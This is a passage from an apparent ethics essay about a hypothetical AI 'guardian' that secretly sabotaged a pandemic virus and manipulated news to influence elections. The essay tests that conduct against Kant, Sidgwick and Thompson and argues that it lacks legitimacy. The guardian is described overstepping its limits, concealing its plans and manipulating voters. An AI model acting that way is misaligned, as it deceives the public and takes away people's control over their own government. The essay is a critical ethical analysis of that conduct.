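The guardian's defenders would point out that tens of millions of people may owe it their lives. It could hardly have asked for consent before sabotaging the virus, because a public vote would have warned the people making it. For similar reasons, doctors operate on unconscious patients without asking them. But the guardian could have asked the voters, and it kept its plan secret because they might have said no.

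Kant argued that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only while they do not know about it. The guardian could have announced that it would stop anyone it found building a pandemic virus, without explaining how, and still have succeeded. Its plan to choose the news in marginal districts needed secrecy, because voters who knew about it would have looked for their news elsewhere. The political theorist Dennis Thompson similarly allows secret operations in a democracy if the public can openly debate and accept the rules under which officials keep things secret.

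The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick was more permissive. He thought it may sometimes be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to recommend openly. The philosopher Bernard Williams later called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. Sidgwick's view could excuse the election campaigns too, if they did enough good. But someone would have to judge whether they did, and most of the evidence would come from the guardian. Police might find the laboratory and the spoiled DNA, but they could not easily establish how far the virus would have spread, and nobody can know how the defeated candidates would have governed.

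In the Zurich dispute, the university similarly thought that the findings were important enough to outweigh a small risk of harm. The moderators replied that OpenAI had already studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on unwilling people, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The guardian also could have acted openly, by arguing under its own name for more spending on disease control and accepting the result if voters disagreed.

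People might forgive the guardian once they knew everything it had done. Their approval would count for more if they had reached it without the guardian's help, but that would be hard to establish after ten years of managed news. They could also have good reason to expect the guardian to keep protecting them from epidemics and still deny that it had any right to choose their government. Preventing a second pandemic would strengthen that expectation but would not give the guardian that right.
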